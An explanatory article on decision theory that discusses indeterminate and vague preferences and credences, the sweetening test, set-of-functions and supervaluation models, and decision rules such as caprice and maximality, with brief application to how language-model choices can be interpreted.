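# Whether AI agents have determinate preferences, and how vague preferences and credences are modelled

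## What it means for a preference or a credence to be indeterminate

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, and it has a preference when it ranks one option above another. A preference is indeterminate when nothing about the agent settles which ranking it has. Credences, or degrees of belief, can also be indeterminate. Someone asked how likely it is that a distant country will hold an election before spring may have no exact probability in mind, not even one that further questioning could uncover. Economists and philosophers have argued about such attitudes since at least the 1950s, mostly using people as examples. The same question now arises for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model asked to choose between two outcomes will usually choose one, but the choice alone doesn't show whether the model already had a determinate preference.

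### Preference, credence and expected utility

Suppose Mara, a clarinettist with a law degree, can accept a job at a law firm or turn it down and audition for an orchestra. If she auditions, she ends up either with a seat in the orchestra or with years of teaching beginners. She prefers the seat to the law job and the law job to the teaching. Her credence (her degree of belief, usually a number from 0 to 1) that she will win the seat is 0.6. Utilities are numbers that stand for how much she values each outcome: say 100 for the seat, 60 for the law job and 20 for the teaching. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by the credence in that outcome:

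EU(audition) = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

Since 68 is more than 60, Mara should audition. If her credence were 0.4, the figure would drop to 52 and she should take the law job. If nothing about Mara settles whether her credence is 0.4 or 0.6, there is no single number to put into the formula.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, derived utilities from preferences between lotteries. If Mara is indifferent between the law job for certain and an even chance of the seat or the teaching, the law job's utility lies exactly halfway between the other two. The method requires an answer to every such comparison, so it assumes completeness, which means that for any options A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them. The statistician Leonard Savage, who derived credences as well as utilities from preferences, made the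 same assumption his first axiom (Cailloux and Destercke, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, 2017). Everyday choices often don't require complete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person choosing among five objects who likes one of them best and so never has to rank the other four.

An agent has a gap in its preferences, which makes them incomplete, when it definitely does not prefer either of two options and definitely is not indifferent between them. Preferences can also be vague. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that Mara prefers a career in law to one in music. She would prefer law on some admissible ways of making her attitude precise, which philosophers call sharpenings, and music on others.

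What could make a preference determinate depends on what preferences are, which has long been disputed. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone. On the simplest such definition, A is at least as good as B for an agent if the agent chooses A from some set that also contains B. An agent that picks something from every possible set then has complete preferences by definition, with no gaps. Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind that lie behind choices, and some of them doubt that machines have any. Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in evaluating options and motivating action, so a machine has preferences if the best theory of its behaviour needs them. The functionalist view is the most useful for studying AI systems because it lets behaviour count as evidence without making every choice decisive.

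### Five things that look like indeterminacy

Not knowing one's own preference is different from having an indeterminate one. Mara may prefer music without having realised it. Her answers might waver at first, but with enough reflection they would settle on the same answer, however she went about reflecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as incompleteness that can be resolved in exactly one way. It distinguishes this from cases that could be resolved in several ways and from cases that nothing resolves, such as a choice between losing the pyramids at Giza and losing the giant panda. The same distinction applies to beliefs. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay defending indeterminate beliefs, explains that an indeterminate credence of "somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6" is not an error bar around the number that one would reach after more thought.

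**Indifference.** An indifferent agent values two options equally and may pick either, on a whim or out of habit. It also ranks them the same way against every other option. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, include this condition in their definition of indifference because an agent that merely cannot compare two options may rank them differently against a third.

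Choice can have a random element, because people slip, get distracted and try things out. If someone takes the same dish 99 times in 100, the natural interpretation is that they firmly prefer it and occasionally lapse. When the other choices come from experimenting, Ok and Tserenjigmid expect the agent to choose its favourite most often and worse options less often. The psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people who repeatedly face the same pair of options often choose differently, even when their tastes show no systematic change. Cailloux and Destercke concede that this is weak evidence against completeness, because a complete ranking plus noise would explain it.

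A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to get C, then B, then A again, which leaves her with the same stamp and 30 cents poorer. Her choices are stable, and her preferences are complete because she prefers one stamp in every pair, but they are inconsistent because they form a cycle.

A preference can depend on context in a settled way. Erna, a polite dinner guest, declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket and takes it when there is also an orange. Her choice changes predictably between the two situations and is always the same within each. Describing the apple more fully, as "the last piece of fruit", removes the apparent inconsistency.

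A preference that shifts with the form of the question is harder to interpret. In one study that Cailloux and Destercke report, people compared a full clean-up of a polluted beach, at $750,000 a year, with a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead named the figure that would make the two options equally attractive, and only 12% of their answers favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count such reversals as evidence of incompleteness, because they define a preference as an attraction that survives irrelevant changes. That conclusion depends heavily on the definition, since one could equally say that people have a settled disposition for each form of question and that the dispositions disagree. The study also compared different groups, so it cannot show how many individuals would have switched. Experiments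 that reword or reorder questions for language models have the same problem.

### The sweetening test

Of the five, indifference is the easiest to mistake for a missing preference, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. The standard way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, so we can return to Mara's example, this time assuming she is guaranteed to succeed in either career.

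1. Ask Mara to compare the law career (A) with the music career (B). She has no preference.
2. Find a slightly better version of the law career, A+, that she definitely prefers to A. A small rise in salary will do.
3. Ask her to compare A+ with B.

If Mara was indifferent between A and B at step 1, she must now prefer A+ to B, because A+ is better than A and A was exactly level with B. If she still has no preference, she was not indifferent at step 1. This is the small-improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces to Savage in 1954 and to a 1958 paper by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Raz applied the same reasoning to how good things are rather than to what people prefer. Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) gives a holiday example in which a slightly better meal on the flight to Reykjavik does not make a week in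 Iceland clearly better than a week in Seoul.

In *Take the sugar*, Caspar Hare (2010) describes having no preference between two options, A and B. He prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A, and B+, an improved version of B, to B, yet he has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+.

An agent might overlook small differences in value, just as people cannot taste one extra grain of sugar in coffee. Sweetening both options helps distinguish this from a preference gap. Suppose an agent notices a difference in utility only when it exceeds 1, and that A has utility 0, B 0.6 and A+ 1.2. The agent notices that A+ is better than A but cannot tell B from either of them. Sweetening only A would therefore suggest a gap even though the agent's utilities are precise. If B is sweetened too, B+ needs a utility above 1.6 to be noticeably better than B. It is then also noticeably better than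 A, which breaks Hare's pattern. This holds for any utilities, provided the threshold is fixed. A threshold that widens when the options are very unlike each other could still reproduce the pattern.

The test also applies to credences. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes someone who cannot say whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, and who gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter in favour of a pause. Later the letter has 40,000 signatures. Someone who had thought the two effects exactly equally likely should now lean towards the pause, but someone with an indeterminate credence may take the new evidence into account and still be unable to say.

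The test cannot distinguish a gap from vagueness. If there is a gap, it is false that Mara prefers law, that she prefers music, and that she is indifferent. If her preference is vague, none of these claims is definitely true or definitely false. In both cases, she lacks a definite preference for A+ at step 3. The small-improvement argument relies on the premise that neither option is better than the other, which a defender of vagueness need not accept. Raising the salary further does not help to tell the two cases apart, because a large enough raise wins Mara over in both.

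Philosophers have therefore had to argue the point on other grounds. John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, calls vagueness "soft" incommensurateness and a true gap "hard", and argues that comparisons of goodness contain only the soft kind. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, finds vagueness the least plausible explanation of hard choices, while acknowledging that most writers on the subject favour it. Chang holds that the options in a hard choice are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

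A person who has not worked out her ranking can also pass the test, since she may be just as unmoved by a small raise. Cailloux and Destercke mention another behavioural sign, a willingness to pay a little to postpone the decision. An indifferent agent has no reason to pay, but a person who expects to discover her preference by waiting does. This sign therefore also separates indifference from the other cases but does little to separate indeterminacy from ignorance.

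### Why a 60/40 split is not enough

A language model chooses by producing text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a prompt asks for a one-letter answer, A or B, the model's choice is a single draw.

Suppose the model answers A in 60% of samples and B in 40% at temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The split becomes about 69 to 31 at temperature 0.5 and about 55 to 45 at temperature 2, and near zero the model answers A every time. The model's internal computation is the same at every temperature, so neither the split nor its disappearance is enough to show whether a preference is vague.

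Even at a fixed temperature, several of the conditions described above would produce a 60/40 split between A and B. Sweetening A to A+ distinguishes some of them. In Luce's simple model of noisy choice, each option has a weight, and the agent chooses it with probability proportional to that weight. If A+ beats A in 99% of samples, its weight is 99 times A's. The 60/40 split means A's weight is 1.5 times B's, so A+ should beat B by about 148 to 1. An agent with a gap could prefer A+ to A just as reliably and still split 60/40 between A+ and B.

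| What lies behind the 60/40 split between A and B | A+ against A | A+ against B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference, with a tie-break that leans towards A | A+ every time | A+ every time |
| Slight preference for A, with Luce-type noise | A+ in 99% of samples | A+ in over 99% |
| Gap or vagueness, with an arbitrary pick | A+ every time | A+ in about 60% |
| Strong preferences that differ between two wordings of the prompt | A+ every time | A+ in about 60% overall, but all or none within each wording |

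It is still possible that an agent has a complete ranking at every moment but weighs salary against music differently from one moment to the next. Such an agent would always take A+ over A, and would take A+ over B about 60% of the time. More generally, Ok and Tserenjigmid consider a standard model in which a random amount is added to each option's utility at every choice. They prove that a fixed but incomplete preference could produce the same pattern of which options the agent sometimes chooses and which it never chooses. With a person, one might hope to observe the change of mind as it happens. A language model ordinarily starts afresh with each sample, and it is hard to say what would make one of these descriptions of it true and the other false.

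## Modelling vague attitudes with sets of functions and with supervaluation

Standard decision theory describes an agent's beliefs with one probability function, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every proposition the agent considers. The set model, a popular formal model of indeterminate attitudes, uses a set of these functions. If nothing settles whether Mara's credence in winning the orchestra seat is 0.4 or 0.6, the set can include functions that assign 0.4, 0.6 and every number in between to that proposition. The agent is more confident of P than of Q if every function in the set gives P the higher number, and its credence in P is imprecise if the functions give P different numbers. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, compares the set to a committee that decides by unanimous vote.

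The expected utility of auditioning rises from 52 if Mara's credence in winning the seat is 0.4 to 68 if it is 0.6, while that of the law job stays at 60. Auditioning has the higher expected utility on functions that put her chances above 0.5, and the law job does on those that put them below 0.5, so the functions in the set do not all rank the two options the same way.

Utilities can be imprecise as well. The full model therefore uses a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function p and a utility function u. The agent strictly prefers A to B when every pair ranks A higher:

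A ≻ B if and only if Σ p(s) × u(A, s) > Σ p(s) × u(B, s) for every pair (p, u) in the set

Here s ranges over possible states of the world, and u(A, s) is the utility of choosing A if s is the actual state. A set of pairs holds more information than two separate sets because it shows which credences go with which utilities.

### A worked example

Assume again that Mara would succeed in either career, so that probabilities drop out. She cares about two things, her income and how much she enjoys the work. On scales chosen for convenience, the law career is A = (10, 4) and the music career is B = (5, 9), with income first. Each utility function scores a career (x, y) as

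w × x + (1 − w) × y

where w is the weight on income. Nothing about Mara settles w exactly, but any value from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. A small raise turns the law career into A+ = (10.5, 4).

| Weight on income (w) | Law, A | Music, B | Law with a raise, A+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.48 | 6.88 | 7.08 | 7.12 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 7.25 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 7.9 |

Law's lead over music is 10w − 5, which is negative below w = 0.5 and positive above it. The raise changes the lead to 10.5w − 5, so the two careers now score equally at about w = 0.476. That is still inside the range, so the functions still rank the careers differently. But they all score A+ above A, by at least 0.2. The sweetening test is designed to detect this pattern. Every function puts law ahead only when law's income figure exceeds 12.5.

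### What the representation theorems assume

Representation theorems show that sets of utility functions can model far more preferences than those in examples built to suit them. Such a theorem proves that any preferences meeting certain conditions behave as if they came from functions of a certain kind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes completeness, yields a single utility function. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a parallel theory that drops completeness but still uses one function at a time. As Cailloux and Destercke point out, if the agent prefers A to B, then u(A) is higher than u(B), but a higher u(A) does not show that the agent prefers A. In Mara's case, the function with w = 0.55 would qualify because it respects every preference on which all the weights agree. But it also scores law at 7.3 and music at 6.8, so that function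 alone does not show that her preferences leave the two careers unranked.

In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order. It also holds under a stronger form of the Archimedean axiom, the axiom meant to exclude options that are infinitely better than others.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, used a set of utility functions and obtained a result that works in both directions. The agent finds one lottery at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. Their theorem keeps the standard axioms apart from completeness:

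- Preferences are transitive. If the agent finds P at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, it finds P at least as good as R.
- Preferences satisfy independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
- Preferences are continuous. If a preference holds at every step as the lotteries approach some limit, it also holds at the limit.

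The possible prizes must also form a compact metric space, which allows sums of money from zero to a million dollars but rules out sums without an upper limit. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* proves that one standard version of the continuity condition guarantees a representing set when the space of options has countable dimension, but not when the dimension is uncountable.

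Dubra and colleagues take the probabilities in each lottery as given. *The shape of incomplete preferences* covers agents whose credences are also unsettled, and derives a set of probability-utility pairs for finitely many states and rewards. Besides dropping completeness, the derivation needs a strengthened axiom to ensure that the utility of a reward does not vary with the state of the world.

All these theorems start from a definite list of an agent's preferences and assume the agent has no others. They show that a set of functions can describe an agent with gaps in its preferences. But a set can also describe vague preferences, so the theorems cannot show that an agent has gaps just because its attitudes fit a set.

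### Two readings of the same set

On the gap reading, "Mara prefers law" means that every function in her set ranks law above music. That is false, and so are the claims that every function ranks music above law and that every function ranks them equally. So she neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them.

Supervaluation treats each function as one sharpening of "Mara prefers law". A claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise indeterminate. At w = 0.45 Mara prefers music, at 0.5 she is indifferent, and at 0.55 she prefers law. Every value of w makes exactly one of these three claims true, so it is determinately true that one of them holds, though none is determinately true.

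| Claim | Gap reading | Supervaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mara prefers law to music | False | Indeterminate |
| Mara prefers music to law | False | Indeterminate |
| Mara is indifferent between them | False | Indeterminate |
| One of the three claims above is true | False | Determinately true |
| Mara prefers law with the raise to law without it | True | Determinately true |

According to Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, Bas van Fraassen and Alan Hájek adopt the supervaluationist reading of credences, while Miriam Schoenfield and Mark Kaplan adopt the reading on which all three comparisons are false.

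The readings also differ over which functions matter. Every score at a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is an average of the scores at the two ends, so if both end functions put one career ahead, all the functions between them do too. A set with just two functions, w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, would therefore give Mara the same incomplete preferences as the whole range. But the two sets differ under supervaluation. If those two functions were the only sharpenings, it would be determinately false that she is indifferent, because neither scores the careers level.

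Supervaluation also allows for degrees. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) measures how close a claim comes to determinate truth by the share of sharpenings on which it is true. If all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 count equally, "Mara prefers law" has degree 0.5. The raise increases the degree to about 0.62, which changes her attitude but doesn't settle it.

An argument that begins "this agent has no preference between A and B" depends on the gap reading. If the agent's preferences are vague, it does not determinately lack a preference. Mara, for example, has one at almost every sharpening in her range.

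### Broome's vagueness and Chang's parity

Broome and Chang disagree about goodness in much the same way. For Broome, on each sharpening of "better", either law is the better career, or music is, or they are equally good. Broome's essay *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) defends this view with the collapsing principle. If the law salary rises gradually, music is clearly the better career at first, and law clearly is by the end. If there were a true gap in between, where neither career is better and they are not equally good, its upper edge would presumably be vague. At some salary near that edge, it would be false that music is better, but neither true nor false that law is better. By the collapsing principle, this asymmetry would make law better after all, so the gap cannot have a vague edge. A sharp edge, at which one more penny a year would make law better, is hard to believe in,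 so Broome concludes that there is only vagueness in between.

An opponent can reject the principle. The claim "law is better" comes closer to being true than "music is better", but this is a fact about the two claims, and it isn't obvious why it should make law a better career than music.

On Chang's view, the three usual comparisons are all false when options are on a par. Rinard notes the analogy with the gap reading of credences. Parity goes further than that reading, because it is a positive relation between the options as well as the absence of the other three. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that people respond differently to hard choices and borderline cases. An arbitrary ruling or a coin toss seems good enough to settle whether a borderline bald man counts as bald, but a coin toss between two careers seems to leave open which is better. The contrast is real, but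 the stakes may explain some of it, since much more depends on a choice of career than on whether someone counts as bald.

Neither argument about goodness automatically applies to preferences. Even if Broome is right that comparisons of goodness contain no gaps, Mara could have a gap in her preferences because nothing in her psychology ranks the two careers.

### Is "credence" a vague word?

Supervaluation is a standard theory of vague language, and *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* (Mahtani 2019) applies it to the word "credence". Mahtani's example is the proposition that a neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in her kitchen cupboard. Someone pressed for an exact credence in it might answer 0.352, but could just as easily have answered 0.353.

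The statistician Bruno de Finetti hoped to measure such numbers with bets. A person names a rate p and must then pay p × S for a ticket that returns S if the proposition is true. A bookmaker chooses S afterwards and may make it negative, which turns the person into the seller. For a fair coin, a person who names any rate except 0.5 risks a bad deal. If the person names 0.8, the bookmaker can set S at £10, and the person pays £8 for a ticket worth £5 on average. With the sardines, the method still produces a number, but the person picks it on a whim. In other, equally close possible situations, the same person would name a different number on the same evidence. Mahtani can only imagine these situations, but researchers can produce something like them with a language model by sampling repeatedly from the same prompt. However, random sampling would vary the answers whatever the model's underlying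 attitudes.

Mahtani's solution is that people do have credences, but that it is vague what they are. Mahtani points out that the reasoning that would deny the person any credence about the sardines would also show that nobody has a resting heart rate. A heart beats at slightly different rates depending on whether its owner rests lying down in a cool room or sitting up in a warm one, and neither is the official way to rest. Yet people do have resting heart rates, even though it is vague exactly what they are. Doctors ask for and use them, and a person's rate is certainly above 20 and below 200 beats a minute.

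On this proposal, each sharpening of the language assigns exactly one number to every combination of person, time and proposition. It is therefore determinately true that a rational person has a precise credence about the sardines, although no particular number is determinately that credence. The orthodox theory that every rational agent has precise credences is then true, but expressed in vague words. Supporters of imprecise credences reject that theory as false and use sets of functions instead.

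Supervaluation and the set model differ in how they compare people's credences. Suppose Mara's credence about the sardines runs from 0.30 to 0.50 and her brother's from 0.31 to 0.51, and his is higher than hers by 0.01 on every sharpening. On supervaluation, it is determinately true that he is more confident. The set model describes each of them with a separate set, and because the two ranges overlap, it needs an additional rule for comparing them. He counts as more confident if the rule requires both ends of his range to be higher than hers, but not if it requires his lowest value to exceed her highest. The same problem arises for one person at two times. Someone who learns that the neighbour does not have more than ten tins should become slightly less confident that she has any, and a defender of sets has to explain what "less confident" means when the old and new ranges overlap. Mahtani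 suggests matching each function in the old set with its updated version in the new one, and concludes that the set model can handle such comparisons only if it is supplemented.

Supervaluation has its own drawback. Many people turned to imprecise credences because they wanted to deny that anyone has an exact credence about sardines or four-leaf clovers. Supervaluation may not satisfy them, because on this view it is determinately true that they have an exact credence, and only indeterminate which one.

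### Beliefs about indeterminate facts

A person's attitudes can also be indeterminate because they concern indeterminate facts. Williams borrows a case from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man, Alpha, steps into a machine called the Cabinet, which disrupts his body and mind so thoroughly that it is indeterminate whether the person who steps out, Omega, is Alpha. Before he goes in, a broker offers him an investment. If Alpha now gives up about $100 he would otherwise spend on some last nights of partying, Omega will receive thousands. Alpha is entirely selfish but cares about his own future.

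Williams derives Alpha's attitudes in steps.

1. Alpha is certain of all the physical facts, including where every particle will be after the Cabinet has done its work. His credences in possible worlds, described in physical terms, are precise.
2. Fix one sharpening of "Alpha is Omega". Each possible world then makes the claim either true or false.
3. On that sharpening, Alpha's credence that he is Omega is his total credence in the worlds that make it true. This comes to 1 on the sharpening that identifies the two men and 0 on the one that does not.
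4. His utilities follow in the same way. Omega's riches count as a benefit to Alpha only on the sharpening on which Alpha is Omega.
5. Collecting the results from every sharpening gives a set of belief-desire pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function.

With Williams's figures, investing is worth 100 and rejecting the offer 10 if Alpha is Omega. If he isn't, investing is worth −100 and rejecting the offer −90. The first pair favours investing and the second favours rejecting the offer. The choice would be much easier if a machine gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving unharmed. Investing would then have an expected utility of 0 and rejecting the offer −40, so he should invest.

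This also explains why Williams does not include the values between the two pairs. Much of the literature on imprecise credences requires the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Averaging Alpha's two credences equally would give him a credence of 0.5 in his survival. That credence would be appropriate for the machine with a 50% survival rate, but no sharpening of the facts about the Cabinet produces it. Williams calls the requirement ad hoc in this setting.

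An indeterminate proposition doesn't always produce an imprecise credence. Suppose the made-up word "hails" is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". If a fair coin lands heads, it is indeterminate whether it has landed hails. But before the toss, the right credence that it will land hails is 0.5 on both sharpenings.

### Does weak evidence require imprecise beliefs?

Some philosophers make a stronger claim for the set model, that a rational agent must sometimes have imprecise credences. Carr distinguishes this claim from the psychological observation that people cannot tell a credence of 0.8 from one of 0.8000000000000001. Isaac Levi argued in 1974 that even people who can have perfectly precise probabilities and utilities often should not have them.

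James Joyce imagines a coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias. A believer with no information about this coin might treat every bias as equally likely, which gives a credence of 0.5 in heads. The same assumption fixes many other credences, such as a credence of exactly 17/101 in getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses. That is 1/606 more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that someone who knows nothing about the coin could have good grounds for such a fine distinction. Hájek and Michael Smithson, in a 2012 paper that Carr discusses, compare having precise credences on thin evidence to reading 4:03 on a digital clock and believing it is 4:03 and 36 seconds.

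Hájek and Smithson also give an argument that does not depend on evidence. According to interpretivism, an agent has whatever credences and utilities make the best sense of its dispositions to act. A finite agent's dispositions never single out one pair of credence and utility functions, so all the pairs that fit equally well describe the agent equally accurately. Carr finds this argument compelling, but only as a defence of agents with imprecise credences. It does not show that any evidence makes such credences compulsory. The argument is still more useful than Joyce's for asking whether an agent's attitudes are determinate, because it concerns which attitudes an agent has. If interpretivism is right, the argument would apply to a language model as readily as to a person.

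They also argue from indeterminate chances. If the frequency of some event drifted between, say, 0.2 and 0.5 without ever approaching a limit, its chance might be the whole interval, and they argue that a rational credence should match it. Carr replies that a credence could respect such a chance by lying inside the interval.

Carr's main objection is that imprecise credences are as arbitrary as precise ones. Suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? If 0.44 seems arbitrary, so does the range from 0.2 to 0.8, because nothing in the evidence favours 0.8 over 0.80001 as its upper end. Carr considers several ways out:

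- Several different ranges might all be reasonable. But a defender of precise credences can equally well allow several different numbers.
- The range might run all the way from 0 to 1. Since people hardly ever know objective chances, nearly all their uncertain beliefs would then look the same. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, adds that such wide ranges prevent learning from experience in some cases.
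- The functions might carry different weights that fade towards the ends of the range. Carr replies that the weights would then do the same work as ordinary credences about which credence the evidence supports, so a single probability function could hold all the information.

A single function can represent ignorance. Someone who gives the factory's coin a 0.5 chance of heads, treating all biases as equally likely, should raise that to 0.8 after seeing three heads in a row, while someone who knows that a coin is fair should stay at 0.5.

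Carr concludes that unspecific evidence may make it indeterminate what one ought to believe, but that this does not mean one ought to have an indeterminate belief. Suppose you promise a friend £100 if he lectures in neon yellow trousers, and he turns up in trousers that are a borderline case of neon yellow. It is indeterminate whether you owe him the money, but it doesn't follow that you must pay him in some indeterminate way, such as by hiding £100 somewhere near him. Similarly, it could be determinately true that one precise credence is the right response in the jellyfish example, but indeterminate which one.

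This is a persuasive answer to Joyce, but it concerns only what evidence requires. Carr accepts that imprecise models may describe real people better. The view also doesn't specify which number to adopt, and Carr thinks it shouldn't, because on this view believers should suspend judgement on that question.

### Does the set have a sharp edge?

Carr's complaint about 0.8 and 0.80001 is one form of the general problem of higher-order vagueness. In the worked example, Mara's weight on income could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. At an income figure of 12.5 for law, the two careers tie on the function with w = 0.4, and law is ahead on all the others. At 12.51, law is ahead on every function. That tiny raise turns her unsettled preference into a determinate one, and it is no easier to say what about Mara puts the boundary there than to say what would make her weight exactly 0.5.

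Rinard argues that both readings of the set have this fault. You are surely more confident that a coin with a 70% bias towards heads will land heads than that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. As the bias shrinks towards zero, there seems to be no exact point at which this stops being true. But the set model puts one at the upper end of your range of credences about the clover, whether that is 0.0001 or 0.000121. On the supervaluationist reading, that point separates the coins for which you are determinately more confident of heads from those for which this is indeterminate. On the gap reading, it separates the coins for which you are more confident of heads from those for which you are not.

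Mahtani answers that "admissible sharpening" is itself vague and needs sharpenings of its own, and so on without end. The original account can still stand, because being written in vague language is no reason to reject it. A defender of sets who replied in the same way would have to replace the set of functions with a set of sets, then with something more complex, and would never reach a model worth keeping. Rinard does not think an endless hierarchy helps, because some comparisons are clear at every level, and there would have to be a sharp line between those and all the rest. Theories that give claims degrees of truth from 0 to 1 have the same problem at the line between degree 1 and anything lower.

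Bowen (2023), in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, uses sets of sets differently. A single set of credence functions represents an agent's determinate attitudes, including its gaps, while a set of such sets represents indeterminate ones. The same method could describe Mara's preferences. Suppose law offers an income of 12, and it is unsettled whether her range of weights is 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.45 to 0.55. With the wider range she has a gap, and with the narrower one she prefers law. It would then be indeterminate whether she has a gap. This method can represent both gaps and vagueness in the same agent, but each set still has exact boundaries.

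Rinard's own, more radical conclusion is that we can avoid sharp lines only by denying that every case either is or isn't one where "you are more confident" is as true as any claim could be. This would mean giving up classical logic, including the law that every claim is either true or not true, and Rinard leaves the replacement to future work. If the principle is right, no description of someone's beliefs can be both completely accurate and as specific as possible.

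Sets of functions remain useful on a more modest interpretation. Rinard proposes to count a set as accurate if everything its functions agree on is true of the agent. The proposal makes an exception for claims such as "there is some exact number that is your credence", where the functions agree that there is a number but not on which. Many sets can then be accurate at once. If Mara's weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it also lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both ranges imply that she prefers law at an income of 17. The narrower one also implies that she prefers law at 14, which the wider one leaves open. Anyone measuring an agent's preferences can report such a range without claiming that it is the narrowest accurate one.

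## How to choose when the functions disagree, and the threat of sure loss

An agent should take an option that every function in its set ranks best, but it needs a further rule when different functions favour different options. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares six such rules, which can select different options even in simple choices. Critics argue that the more permissive rules let an agent pass up a sure gain. Some of them conclude that rational agents cannot have imprecise credences or incomplete preferences.

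### Four rules applied to one choice

Suppose Mara can take one of three free tickets. Her credence in some proposition H runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Ticket L gives her 10 units of utility if H is true and nothing otherwise, ticket R gives her 10 if H is false and nothing otherwise, and ticket S gives her 4 for certain. The expected utilities of L and R depend on which credence she uses.

| Credence in H | L | R | S |
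| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

S is never the best ticket, because L and R are both worth 5 at a credence of 0.5, and one of them is worth more at any other credence. But L is worth less than S when the credence is below 0.4, and R is worth less than S when it is above 0.6.

Caprice permits an act if and only if at least one function in the set ranks it best. It allows Mara to take L or R and forbids S. The name comes from Brian Weatherson, whose *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* argues that earlier proposals were incoherent and offers a more modest one. Isaac Levi had long defended the same test under the name E-admissibility.

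The statistician Peter Walley defended a more lenient rule, maximality, which permits an act unless some single alternative beats it on every function. Neither L nor R beats S on every function, so Mara may take any of the three tickets.

The worst-case rule, also known as maximin, is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility across the functions is highest. The lowest expected utility is 3 for L, 3 for R and 4 for S, so Mara must take S.

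In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015), Rinard applies supervaluation to permissibility. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible on every function. If the functions differ, it is indeterminate whether the agent may perform the act. S is impermissible on every function, so it is determinately impermissible. L is permissible on the functions that put H at 0.5 or above and impermissible on the others, so it is indeterminate whether Mara may take it. It is also indeterminate whether she may take R. Rinard thinks philosophers overlooked this view because they all assumed that a decision theory must classify every act as either permissible or impermissible.

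| Rule | L | R | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caprice | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Maximality | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Worst-case rule | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |
| Rinard's theory | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Determinately impermissible |

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, discusses an almost identical choice and argues that maximality is wrong to allow the safe option. If S paid 6 instead of 4, it would be the best ticket at any credence between 0.4 and 0.6, which seems relevant to whether Mara may take it. Caprice forbids S at 4 and allows it at 6, whereas maximality allows it in both cases because it only compares options two at a time. Levi also draws an analogy with belief, arguing that people should not choose an option that is not best on any function they still consider open, just as they should not accept a claim they have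 ruled out as impossible.

Caprice also, oddly, lets Mara take S when the only alternative is L, or when the only alternative is R, but not when all three tickets are available. Nobody with a precise credence would choose this way, because any credence low enough to make S as good as L also makes R better than S. Levi accepts the result as a normal consequence of indeterminate belief. A defender of S could reply that every function ranks some ticket above S, but they don't all rank the same one above it, and Mara can't ask for "whichever of L and R is better".

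She could toss a fair coin, though, and take L on heads and R on tails. That plan is worth 5 on every function, which is always more than S, so maximality then forbids S too. Walley observed that the two rules always agree when the agent can choose any lottery over its options. Levi replies that most real choices don't include all those lotteries. The coin also helps only if Mara abides by the result. If she follows the worst-case rule and the coin lands heads, she will want S, whose worst case is 4, instead of L, whose worst case is 3.

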